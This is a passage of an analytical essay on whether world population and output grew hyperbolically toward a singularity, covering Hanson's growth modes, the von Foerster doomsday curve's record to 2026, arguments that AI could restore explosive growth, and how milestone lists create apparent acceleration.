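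Garfinkel replied that the papers usually name the same cause, the start of intensive agriculture, which reached regions at different times. But he did not know whether the archaeologists had dated intensive agriculture independently or inferred its start from the rise in population. He put the chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one in three. He also stopped relying on the genetic estimates he had used, after a commenter explained that they track genetic diversity, which can fall while the population grows, for example when one tribe wipes out another and takes its land.

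Researchers had inferred population booms and busts in several parts of the world, but in 2024 they still did not know whether early farming itself tended to produce them. In *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, Roe and Hinz (2024) set out to measure how common busts were after farming arrived.

Even if every region grew in jumps, the world total could look smooth, because jumps at different dates average out. Similarly, the economic historian Anton Howes noted in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming.

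### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, presents the best-developed model of history as a series of jumps. Hanson used 54 data points going back two million years. They came from Bradford De Long's estimates of world output, except that he replaced most of those before 10,000 BCE with population estimates that draw on genetics.

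In Hanson's simpler version, world output is the sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. All four exist from the start, but the faster ones begin so small that they have no visible effect until they catch up with the slower ones, and total growth then speeds up. He reports an average error of 1.8% for this model, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

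He could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year term, which seemed to be there only to make the move from farming to industry gradual enough. So he tried another way of combining the modes. If x and y are the outputs of an old mode and a new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode, and when a is close to zero the switch is very slow. Three modes were now enough, though the two values of a leave the model with as many free parameters as before. The average error was 1.7%.

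| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Doublings of world output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In Hanson's model, the value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which makes that switch sharp, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which makes it take centuries. Because the switch to industry is so slow, industry becomes the largest mode only in 2020, and the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, much more slowly than industry's own rate.

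To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. Farming doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Hunting doubled about 150 times as fast as brain size in the largest-brained animals, whose growth he treated as an earlier mode. Applying these ratios to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

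His dates for the next mode are much less precise. If industry adds as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Using the growth of brains instead gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson also refitted both models to data ending in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the switch to industry around 2060. The three-mode model also implies that doubling times should by now be shrinking from 15 years toward 6, but GWP grew 3.5% a year in the 2010s, which is a doubling time of about 20 years.

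A larger problem is that the forecast rests on three ratios, one of which compares an economy with the size of animal brains. Holden Karnofsky found Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but he writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

The sum of exponentials also makes no sense if taken literally. Roodman objected that it puts the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, in the world of two million years ago. In Hanson's first version, the term that doubles every 15 years becomes the largest in 1903. Extrapolated back to the year 1, that term halves about 127 times, which leaves an industrial economy worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a cent.

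Hanson suggested a more sensible interpretation, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. He also considered a version in which the number of chances to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. This is close to Kremer's theory, because a bigger world accelerates sooner, but the acceleration comes in jumps.

### Nielsen's unbroken hyperbolas

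Ron Nielsen argued almost the opposite, that there was no jump to explain. When B is exactly 1, one divided by the population falls along a straight line. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, plotted world population this way and found three straight stretches, covering about 89% of the period:

- from 10,000 to 500 BCE, with growth rising from 0.01% to 0.25% a year;
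- from 500 to 1200 CE, with growth rising from 0.07% to 0.12%;
- from 1400 to 1950, with growth rising from 0.16% to 1.14%.

Nielsen attributes the break between 1200 and 1400 to the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and three other catastrophes. He finds no stagnation and no takeoff. His last fitted line continues unbroken through the Industrial Revolution, which he concludes had no effect on world population growth.

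His third stretch supports Christiano's case for continuous acceleration, because a switch from one constant growth rate to another would not keep the rate rising for five centuries.

The earlier stretches are much less convincing. A line of this kind reaches zero at the singularity date, which is about 103 CE for the first line, according to Nielsen's constants. Population growth instead fell to about a quarter of its earlier rate between 500 BCE and 500 CE. The singularity dates for the other two lines are about 2013 and 2037. So in Nielsen's account, the supposedly stable process slowed sharply once and then resumed on a different path.

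His account is also no simpler than Hanson's, since it needs ten numbers and each of Hanson's models needs eight. Each of his three lines has two constants, and the other four numbers are the dates at which the lines begin and end before 1950. Nielsen calls the data since the year 1 "of exceptionally good quality" on the grounds that independent estimates agree to within 10% for most of the period. But Guinnane shows that many such estimates are not independent. The largest break in Nielsen's curve also falls around the year 1, where the estimates disagree most.

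### The case for continuous acceleration

Christiano argued that continuous acceleration should be the default because it is the simpler theory. A step model with three exponentials has more parameters, so it will fit better even if it is wrong, and any particular version of it has a lower prior probability. He also suspected that people take the step model seriously only because they have learned to see the agricultural and industrial revolutions as sudden. He thought it inconsistent to trust that tradition while dismissing ancient population figures as guesswork.

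This is a good argument against Hanson's models, which have eight free parameters, while a general hyperbola has three. It is weaker against Garfinkel's single transition, which has only four (a starting level, a slow growth rate, a fast growth rate and the date of the change), or five if the change takes time.

Christiano's other main argument was that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 badly, because the growth rate kept rising for centuries. This is also the only period for which Garfinkel considers the figures at all reliable. Garfinkel answered that a move from farming to industry could take several hundred years and need not look like two exponentials added together. Figures for much of the world are guesses until after 1800. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also raised population in Europe and Asia after 1500, which he regarded as a one-off event.

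Each of these answers is plausible, but they allow the transition to have almost any shape, so data after 1500 can hardly count against the theory. Christiano complained that the theory becomes less useful as it becomes more flexible, because it then predicts only that growth sometimes speeds up, perhaps soon.

In an addendum, Garfinkel gave reasons for believing in a transition that don't depend on population figures. As far as he could tell, most prominent economic historians believe in one. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology, made negligible progress in the same period. This fits poorly with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. Preindustrial economies also had to get nearly all their energy from plants, burned as fuel or eaten by people and animals, and this may have put a soft limit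 on growth.

Christiano thought that models like Roodman's include enough randomness to explain Britain's lead. Their random variation is on the order of 500 years, so an industrial revolution in China a few centuries after Britain's would not have been surprising. Garfinkel reported a near-consensus among economic historians that China was not heading toward an industrial revolution anytime soon. The two positions are compatible if "soon" means within a century or two, which is a short time in models that cover 12,000 years.

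### B equal to 1 and B above 0

Roodman agreed with much of Christiano's case but added that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. A growth rate proportional to size means B = 1, roughly Kremer's value, but any B above zero is enough for a singularity. Roodman suggested that "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" would have been a better title if the question was whether B equals 1.

The two hypotheses make very different predictions for the ancient world. Kremer's population figures rise about 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. The growth rate should also have risen 42-fold if B is 1, but only 6.5-fold if B is 0.5. Between the year 1 and 1500, population rose 2.5-fold, so growth should have become only 1.6 times as fast if B is 0.5. A 50% error in the year-1 figure is enough to hide that increase.

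Garfinkel's interval for B, using data up to 1700, is −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 but includes both 0.4 and zero. He conceded that B above zero was the more important hypothesis, and that he had started with B = 1 and never fully rewritten the essay. He had also not said what would count as confirmation. With perfect data, he said, he would want an estimate for 5000 BCE to 1700 that was not significantly below 0.5.

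Roodman's other reply was that growth in jumps can also end in a singularity. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, since GWP in 1820 was higher than his own model predicted. But if each mode is much faster than the last, the modes also become much shorter. If each lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode with a two-week doubling time lasts 18 weeks, the next about 20 hours, and the one after that 8 minutes. Starting from the 18-week mode, an infinite series of them would take only a little over four months.

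A series of jumps like this follows a hyperbola. In Hanson's three-mode model, the doubling time halved 7.9 times at the switch to farming, after output had doubled 8.9 times. It halved 7.2 times at the switch to industry, after 7.6 doublings. The ratio of halvings to doublings, B, averages about 0.9. Hanson did not expect the jumps to continue forever, and thought growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next mode.

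### What is left of the hyperbolic claim

The historical data do not establish that growth accelerated steadily before about 1500, or that it was constant. The result depends on a handful of guesses, and at least one of the most important was chosen to lie on a smooth curve. Garfinkel concluded that a noisy hyperbola and a single transition were "at least comparably plausible", though he leaned toward the transition. Christiano still favored continuous acceleration but agreed that the evidence for it had become thinner.

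Both sides accept that growth became much faster over history and could do so again. Garfinkel thinks that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the record by itself should make another jump more likely than not. Karnofsky, who used accelerating growth to argue that this could be the most important century in history, thinks his conclusions would still hold if growth came in distinct modes, though with somewhat weaker support. Open Philanthropy, Roodman's employer, argues in a report that even someone who trusts none of these models should not rule out faster growth, since 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to do so.

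A singularity date can't be extrapolated from a few irregular jumps. Roodman's projected date of 2047 depends on treating all 12,000 years as a single process with one value of B. If the Industrial Revolution was a separate event, growth rates in ancient farming societies provide very little evidence about when growth will next accelerate.

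## What happened to the hyperbolic predictions after 1960

Ancient population figures are too uncertain to show whether growth was hyperbolic, but those since 1960 are far better and make a fairer test. Von Foerster and colleagues published their population curve in November 1960 with all its constants fixed, so they could not have fitted it to later data.

### Population by decade

The table compares their curve with the world's actual population. The figures up to 2010 are averages of published estimates, taken from Taagepera's *A world population growth model* (2014). The 2023 figure comes from the World Bank, whose data Yakovenko used to refit the curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). The last figure extends to November a UN-based projection for 1 July from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The final column is a null model that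 holds growth constant from 1960 at the 1950s rate of 1.84% a year.

| Date | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population | Constant growth from 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 2023 | about 50 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | 10.3 |

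For thirty years the curve was too low, but never by more than 11%. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, when the two columns cross. By 2010 the curve was 59% too high.

The growth rates diverged much earlier. In the 1960s, population grew 1.9% a year, while the curve predicted 1.6%. In the 1970s, both rates were 1.9%. In the 1980s, actual growth fell to 1.7% while the curve's rose to 2.4%, and in the 1990s the rates were 1.3% and 3.1%. This fits *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), which puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. But anyone comparing totals would have missed the change, because population had built up a lead in the 1960s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead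 of Schedule". Population was still about 8% ahead of the curve then, although its growth rate had been below the curve's for roughly a decade.

Part of that lead had little to do with the theory behind the curve. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates quickly in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, so population surged. This was part of what demographers call the demographic transition, in which death rates fall, population grows fast for a few decades, and then birth rates fall too. The surge made the hyperbola look right until birth rates fell.

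The null model, which assumed that the 1950s trend would continue, was more accurate than the hyperbola at every date after 1960. It was within 2% of the actual population until 1990, and its error in 2000 was 5%, against 14% for the hyperbola. The hyperbola did worse even though it had described two thousand years of population to within about 7%.

Taagepera argues that the break came even earlier. He fitted a hyperbola to the years 400 to 1900 and got a singularity date of 1980, but the curve was 12% too high by 1940 and 39% too high by 1960. In his view, analysts who included data from after 1900 got later dates because growth had already started to fall behind. He started in 400 because population had barely changed over the previous four centuries, so his date depends on where he started as well as where he stopped. The two datasets give singularity dates 47 years apart.

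### The day itself

The world had about 8.33 billion people on 13 November 2026, if the UN-based projection is right. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July, so even now the total is uncertain by about 1%.

The original estimate had a margin of 5.5 years, so the predicted date could be as late as 2032. But a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2032 would be growing about 18% a year today, while population is growing 0.83% a year.

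Nobody involved seems to have expected the prediction to come true. The predicted doomsday date is von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that he wanted to show that models with a fixed ceiling were hopeless, and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

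### How the loop broke

The 1960 paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to roughly halve the birth rate of the time, to a little over two children per family. The methods under discussion included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

The birth rate did fall by roughly half (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*), and in most countries couples chose smaller families without any such tax. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. The equation did not allow for it, but the paper had called for smaller families.

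Kremer's loop between people and ideas works only if extra output leads to more people, as it did for most of history. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, for reasons that include longer schooling, paid work for women, contraception and lower child mortality. Output kept rising, but world population growth, according to Roodman, peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Biological limits would have broken the hyperbola by the early 2000s even if fertility had stayed high. Births alone have rarely made any country grow much faster than 4% a year, and the 1960 curve passed that rate in about 2002. Shendruk notes that the curve implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025. Population could still have gone on growing at 2% or 3% a year, and the transition explains why it didn't.

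### World output

World output is a weaker test, because nobody published an output curve in 1960 that could be checked against later data. The formula from Korotayev's group, which becomes infinite in 2005, came decades later but used data only up to 1973. It gives about $16 trillion for 1973, close to the actual figure, and $560 trillion for 2000, when actual output was about $37 trillion.

The year the data end matters a great deal. Angus Maddison's figures show world output growing about 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 3% a year over the next 25 years. Data ending in 1973 therefore include the fastest growth in history without the slowdown that followed.

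Roodman's fit to data ending in 2000 also overpredicted growth. Its median singularity date was 2031, which, with B at about 0.55, implies growth of about 5.9% a year in 2000 and more each year after that. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year.

The boom after 1950 included a good deal of rebuilding and catching up in Europe and Japan, and its end probably accounts for much of the later slowdown in output growth. Slower population growth doesn't explain the timing, although it should slow technical progress if ideas come from people. Population growth fell only from about 1.9% to 1.7% a year between Maddison's two periods, while output growth fell by nearly two percentage points, so most of the drop was in output per person. A fall in births around 1970 also could not have reduced the number of inventors by 1975.

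The broken loop better explains why growth has not sped up again since. In the standard models, technology advances faster only if the number of researchers keeps growing faster or each researcher becomes more productive. When richer societies' populations stop growing, they can still send a larger share of their people into research, and they have done so, but that share cannot rise forever.

### A finished phase or an interrupted one

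On one reading, the hyperbola described a phase of history that ended with the transition. If ideas need people, growth looks likely to slow. The UN expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), and the Census Bureau expects 10.6 billion in 2092. After that, fewer people would be looking for new ideas each year unless the share working in research kept rising.

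The other reading is that the loop lost one link, which AI could replace. Tom Davidson made this case in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as GWP growing more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent pace. If AI systems could do research, output could buy more chips and AI systems, which would produce new ideas in place of people. Davidson considered this a serious possibility for this century but did not forecast a date.

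A simple model shows why the link matters so much. Suppose output depends on technology, machines and workers, with an exponent of one-third on machines and two-thirds on workers. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, so growth from machines alone fades out. Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Output is then technology times machines:

Y = A·K

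If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, the stock of machines, K, grows at the rate s·A, where A is the level of technology and wear and tear is ignored. Any improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently. If A improves at a constant rate, output follows a double exponential. If the machines also do the research, A improves faster as K grows, and output follows a hyperbola again.

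Most of the disagreement is about the model's assumption that nothing else is scarce. Suppose every task is essential, and machines take over 90% of them while the other 10% still need people. Moving all the workers to the remaining tasks raises output tenfold at most, and then growth depends on people again. Scarce energy, legal requirements for human approval or experiments that take a fixed time could limit growth in the same way. Davidson took such bottlenecks seriously, which is largely why his conclusion is about plausibility.

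Both readings predict steady growth between the transition and the arrival of AI that can do research, so we can't use the record from 1960 to about 2020 to tell which is right. That requires much more recent data on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus searched ordinary economic statistics for early signs that information technology was restoring the loop and pushing the economy toward ever faster growth.

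He argued that the answer depends on how easily information can replace other things. Computing gets cheaper every year. If buyers shift enough spending toward it that its share of the economy rises, total growth accelerates, because computing is the fastest-improving sector. If they can't replace other goods with it, computing's share of spending shrinks as its price falls. Slow sectors such as haircuts and nursing then come to dominate spending, and growth slows.

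The same reasoning applies to production. If machines can readily replace workers, several things should be visible well before a singularity:

- productivity should grow faster and faster;
- the share of income going to owners of capital should climb toward 100%;
- the stock of capital should grow ever faster relative to output.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth, the most direct sign, was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that it would take many decades to reach a level that mattered.

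His tests are a useful check on anyone who sees a singularity in the smooth growth of computing power, because the rest of the economy was not responding as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about the future, because they measure how well the information technology of the time replaced labor, and Davidson's argument concerns technology that would replace it much better. A rising capital share could also have other causes, such as weaker unions or more market power for large firms, so a positive result would not prove much by itself.

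### How much a good fit could support

Yakovenko's refit shows that a close fit to past data does little to determine what comes next. Using data up to 2023, he found that the hyperbola fits from 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030, but the data fall below it after 2000. He covered both periods with one formula that replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Taagepera's formula for the same slowdown gives a population that is above 9 billion and still rising in 2050, and that levels off at 10.2 billion.

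Both formulas follow the population record closely for centuries, but their forecasts for about 2062 differ by more than 3 billion people. Yakovenko's predicted peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 already looks too low. The World Bank's count was 8.06 billion in 2023, and at recent growth rates it would have passed 8.23 billion by 2026. Taagepera's formula gave 8.30 billion for 2030, a total that the UN-based projection reached in July 2026.

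The population data did not firmly fix the singularity date either. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette got reasonable fits to data up to 2000 with singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, by letting the exponent vary between 0.88 and 1.14.

The long fits did support the claim that larger populations grew faster over some long stretches of the past, as they would if people and technology reinforced each other. Roodman goes somewhat further and takes the predicted infinity as a sign that such a system is unstable. He thinks the equation stops working when a factor it omits becomes important. For population, that factor was how many children people wanted once they were no longer poor. Two thousand years of world population totals contained almost no information about it, because until the 20th century most of the world had never been rich enough for it to matter.

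## How a chosen list of milestones creates an accelerating curve

Much popular evidence for a coming singularity consists of lists of important events, from the Big Bang or the origin of life to the Internet, on which the gaps between entries shrink toward the present. Unlike world population, which has a true value at any date even if nobody knows it, these lists don't measure an underlying quantity. Two ordinary habits of the people who make them would produce shrinking gaps even if important events had always happened at a steady rate.

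### The plots and the lists behind them

The usual graph has logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the wait until the next event on the list. In the best-known list, life began 4 billion years ago, 2 billion years before the next entry. Writing and the wheel appeared 4,907 years ago, 2,470 years before the next entry, and the steam engine appeared 225 years ago, 125 years before the next. Each wait is about half the event's age, so the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

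The physicist Theodore Modis compiled his list of 28 "canonical milestones" in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He started with 302 dates from 13 lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and a set of milestones from the biochemist Paul Boyer, for which Modis supplied the dates. He added the thirteenth list himself because, of the other twelve, only Sagan's covered the 20th century. He then sorted all the dates into time bins, longer for older dates, and chose the bins so that each contained one cluster, which became a milestone. The first milestone is the Big Bang, and the last combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome in a single entry dated 1995.

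The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought this material to a large audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which plots the canonical milestones in one chart and fifteen separate lists in another. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, counts only twelve of the fifteen lists as independent and mentions that some of the data came from a class assignment a biology professor had posted online.

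Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, drew up a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", running from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared it with Modis's. The two men worked without knowing of each other, and none of Panov's 30 sources was among those Modis used. Korotayev divided one by each wait to get a rate of events per year, then fitted a hyperbola to the rates. For Modis's list he found

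events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the date. For Panov's list the constant is 1.886 and the singularity date is 2027. R² is 0.999 in both cases. Korotayev had doubted the accuracy of both lists, and this agreement persuaded him that evolution on Earth has followed one simple law for 4 billion years. He doesn't expect a singularity, though, and reads the date as the point around which change starts to slow.

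As with the GWP formula from Korotayev's group, the high R² is weak evidence. The intervals between milestones span eight orders of magnitude, so a curve that is typically off by 20% still has an R² of about 0.999. The singularity date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation gave 2004, while Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a similar list.

### Equal space for every factor of ten

Suppose a compiler gives each factor of ten in age the same number of entries, so that the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago gets as many as the period from 1,000 to 100 years ago. With k evenly spaced entries per factor of ten, each entry is r = 10^(1/k) times as old as the next. After an entry of age a comes one of age a/r, so the wait between them is

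wait = a − a/r = a·(1 − 1/r)

The wait is proportional to the age, and on the log-log graph the entries fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. Dividing one by the wait gives a rate of C/a, where C = r/(r − 1). If the compiler worked at date T, an event at date t has age T − t, and therefore

events per year = C / (T − t)

This is Korotayev's equation, with the date the list was compiled in place of the date of the singularity. The compiler's spacing of the milestones produces an exact hyperbola, whatever the events were.

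The constant C depends only on how many entries the compiler includes. Three entries per factor of ten in age give a C of 1.87, and a list in which each entry is exactly twice as old as the next gives 2. Korotayev's values of 2.054 and 1.886 are close together because they come from two authors' lists, both of moderate length.

The derivation puts the singularity at about 2000 for Modis's list, while Korotayev's fit puts it at 2029. The difference comes from the last few entries. A compiler who kept listing three milestones per factor of ten in age, counting back from 2000, would include events roughly 50, 23, 11 and 5 years old, but Modis has nothing between 1950 and 1995. The missing entries lengthen the last gap between milestones, which pushes the fitted date later. Few people are confident about what mattered in the past few decades, so such lists will usually give a date some years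 after they were compiled.

Those last few entries almost entirely determine the date. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, the interval after the steam engine implies a singularity in 2032, and the next two intervals imply 2003 and 2042. The three intervals before the steam engine imply 1611, 2411 and 2106. The agreement on a date around 2029 therefore comes from three intervals, and Modis supplied much of the 20th-century data.

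Some compilers space their entries by a grid. In Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. His list has roughly one entry per calendar day between 620 million and 41 million years ago, and roughly one per calendar second for the last 4,800 years. Within each stretch, the events do not speed up. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling time buckets, and treated this as a flaw in one source. But Modis's own method assigns one milestone to each of a series of lengthening bins, which builds the same kind of spacing into the final list. His defense is that he saw the clusters in the data before he chose the bins.

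The 2006 blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* derived the proportional gaps in much the same way and suggested why people space events like this. Someone living in 1600 could have named as many world-changing events from the previous century as we can name from the 20th. A modern author reduces those earlier events to the Reformation but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separately.

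The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that history may seem to accelerate because of how people remember it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he listed milestones separated by intervals that each last half as long as the one before, converging on 2040. The list starts with modern humans leaving Africa, 512 lifetimes of 80 years before that date, and continues with the bow and arrow at 256 lifetimes and farming at 128. He then advised readers to distrust the list. He had allowed an error of about 10% on each date, and the entry for about 1400 covers events from the Mongol Empire to the Reformation. He also admitted that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the singularity. He suggested that people and history books may give the same amount of space to each interval as they look back, while the intervals double in length. If so, important events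 would always seem to be accelerating, which would explain why every age has had prophets announcing that the end is near.

One can accept this criticism without rejecting the idea of a singularity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) repeats Schmidhuber's warning about the data in Kurzweil's plots, but also says a singularity may already be unavoidable.

### Keeping only "the biggest since"

The second derivation assumes that important events happen at a constant rate and that their sizes vary at random in the same way in every era. It does not assume that anyone spaces entries evenly. A person looking back keeps an event on the list only if no later event has been as big. People often judge storms, wars and inventions this way.

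An event with m later events makes the list only if it is the biggest of the m + 1 events from that point on. Each of them is equally likely to be the biggest, so its chance is 1/(m + 1). The newest event is certain to be on the list, the one before it has a chance of one in two, and the oldest of 1,000 events has a chance of one in 1,000. The expected number of survivors is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

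If the 1,000 events happened one per year, the survivors are spread like this:

| Years before the present | Events that happened | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 | 2.3 |
| 11 to 100 | 90 | 2.3 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 2.9 |

The latest century supplies 5.2 of the 7.5 entries and the earliest century only 0.1, although a hundred events happened in each.

The waits between entries shrink as well. After an entry of age a, the next entry must be the biggest of all later events, because any event between the two is followed by a bigger one and drops out. That biggest event is equally likely to be any of the later ones, so its date is uniformly distributed between the entry and now, and the average wait is a/2. A steady process has again produced waits that are proportional to age and shrink to zero at the date of compilation.

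The rule has no adjustable constants, yet it predicts roughly the right spacing. Over many steps, each entry should typically be about 2.72 times as old as the next. Korotayev reports that Panov found each phase on his list to be shorter than the one before it by a factor of 2.67.

That match is partly luck, because the real lists are too regular. Under the "biggest since" rule, one entry in ten should be more than ten times as old as the next, and others should be only slightly older. In Modis's list, leaving out the final step, every entry is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next. Under the rule, each step has about a 40% chance of falling in that range, so 25 in a row would happen in fewer than one in a billion lists. The rule can explain why milestones crowd together, but a preference for even spacing, or Modis's choice of bins, must have made the ratios more regular.

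Selection does not always exaggerate recent progress. Some datasets of AI models include only those that were larger than every earlier model. If model sizes had no trend, that rule would leave fewer entries toward the present.

### What a compiler in 1900 would have found

The end-date test can distinguish a real hyperbola from a selection artifact. If Korotayev's equation for Modis's list described the real rate of important events, a careful historian in 1900 would have found them occurring about once every 63 years, and a fit to the historian's list would have given a singularity around 2029. If either selection rule produced the curve, the historian would have listed several events from the 1880s and 1890s, and the fit would have given a singularity near 1900.

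An analyst can run the test on a series such as population by deleting the recent data, but this doesn't work for a list of milestones. If someone made an evenly spaced list in 2000 and then erased everything after 1900, the remaining entries would still be spaced according to their distance from 2000. The fitted date would not change, and the test would not detect the artifact. The test requires a list compiled in 1900, or at least one limited to events that people considered important at the time.

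The writer Kevin Kelly described the same test in words. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he pointed out that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly reproduced a chart by the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended Kurzweil's line from about 30 years ago to the present. Drum asked in Washington Monthly why the singularity was not already imminent, when Kurzweil expected it in about 40 years.

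Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a straight line can be extended into the future only if the time axis is linear, and that the milestone charts were meant to show only that change had accelerated. He is right about the axis, since a logarithmic scale of time before the present can't show the future. But this means that he can't get a date from the charts, and both selection rules produce the acceleration he claims.

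Kelly overstated his case when he wrote that any log-log graph will show a singularity now. Events that arrive at a steady rate, with none left out, have the same wait at every age and make a horizontal line. He also treated hyperbolic growth as if it were exponential, but a true hyperbola has a fixed singularity date. Korotayev let that date vary instead of fixing it at the present, so Kelly's point about the graph doesn't affect Korotayev's fit, though the way the compilers chose the entries does. In comments on a 2026 republication of the essay, Kelly accepted a reader's point that society could still change abruptly, whatever the shape of the growth curve.

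Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at three milestones. Printing had come to Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would shrink to zero in 1540. That did not happen, and today's historians would add many events to that period and remove others.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis never believed in the singularity that others inferred from his list. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the wait until the next one, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The change is then one divided by the wait, which Korotayev uses as a rate. Modis fitted this change against the milestone's position on the list instead of its date.

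Modis fitted two curves to the milestones. In the first, change grows by a constant factor of about 2.1 per milestone, so each wait is less than half the last. This curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018 and 2020, and infinitely many by about 2023. The second is the slope of an S-curve, which rises, peaks and falls. It peaked around 1990 and put the next milestone in 2033. The S-curve fitted slightly better, but the data did not rule out the first curve, and Modis rejected it mainly because he considered its forecasts absurd. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that the milestones forecast for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared.

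The next milestone he recognized was AI, in 2023, 28 years after the Internet. The S-curve had predicted a gap of 38 years, and the other curve a gap of about 13.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* argues that all natural growth that looks exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve. In a reply printed with the paper, Kurzweil said that each computing technology does follow an S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one levels off, so calculations per second per dollar keep growing. He did not defend the milestone chart there. Calculations per second per dollar are a better basis for his forecasts than the chart, because engineers can measure them in the same units in any decade.

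The S-curve has the same weakness as the hyperbola, since it comes from the same list. By Modis's account, the trend is purely exponential until the Renaissance, so only the latest half-dozen milestones show it bending. The strongest sign of a bend in the original list is the 45-year gap between the 1950 and 1995 milestones, which is barely shorter than the 50-year gap before it. A compiler who hesitates to call anything recent a milestone will produce such a gap whenever the list is made.

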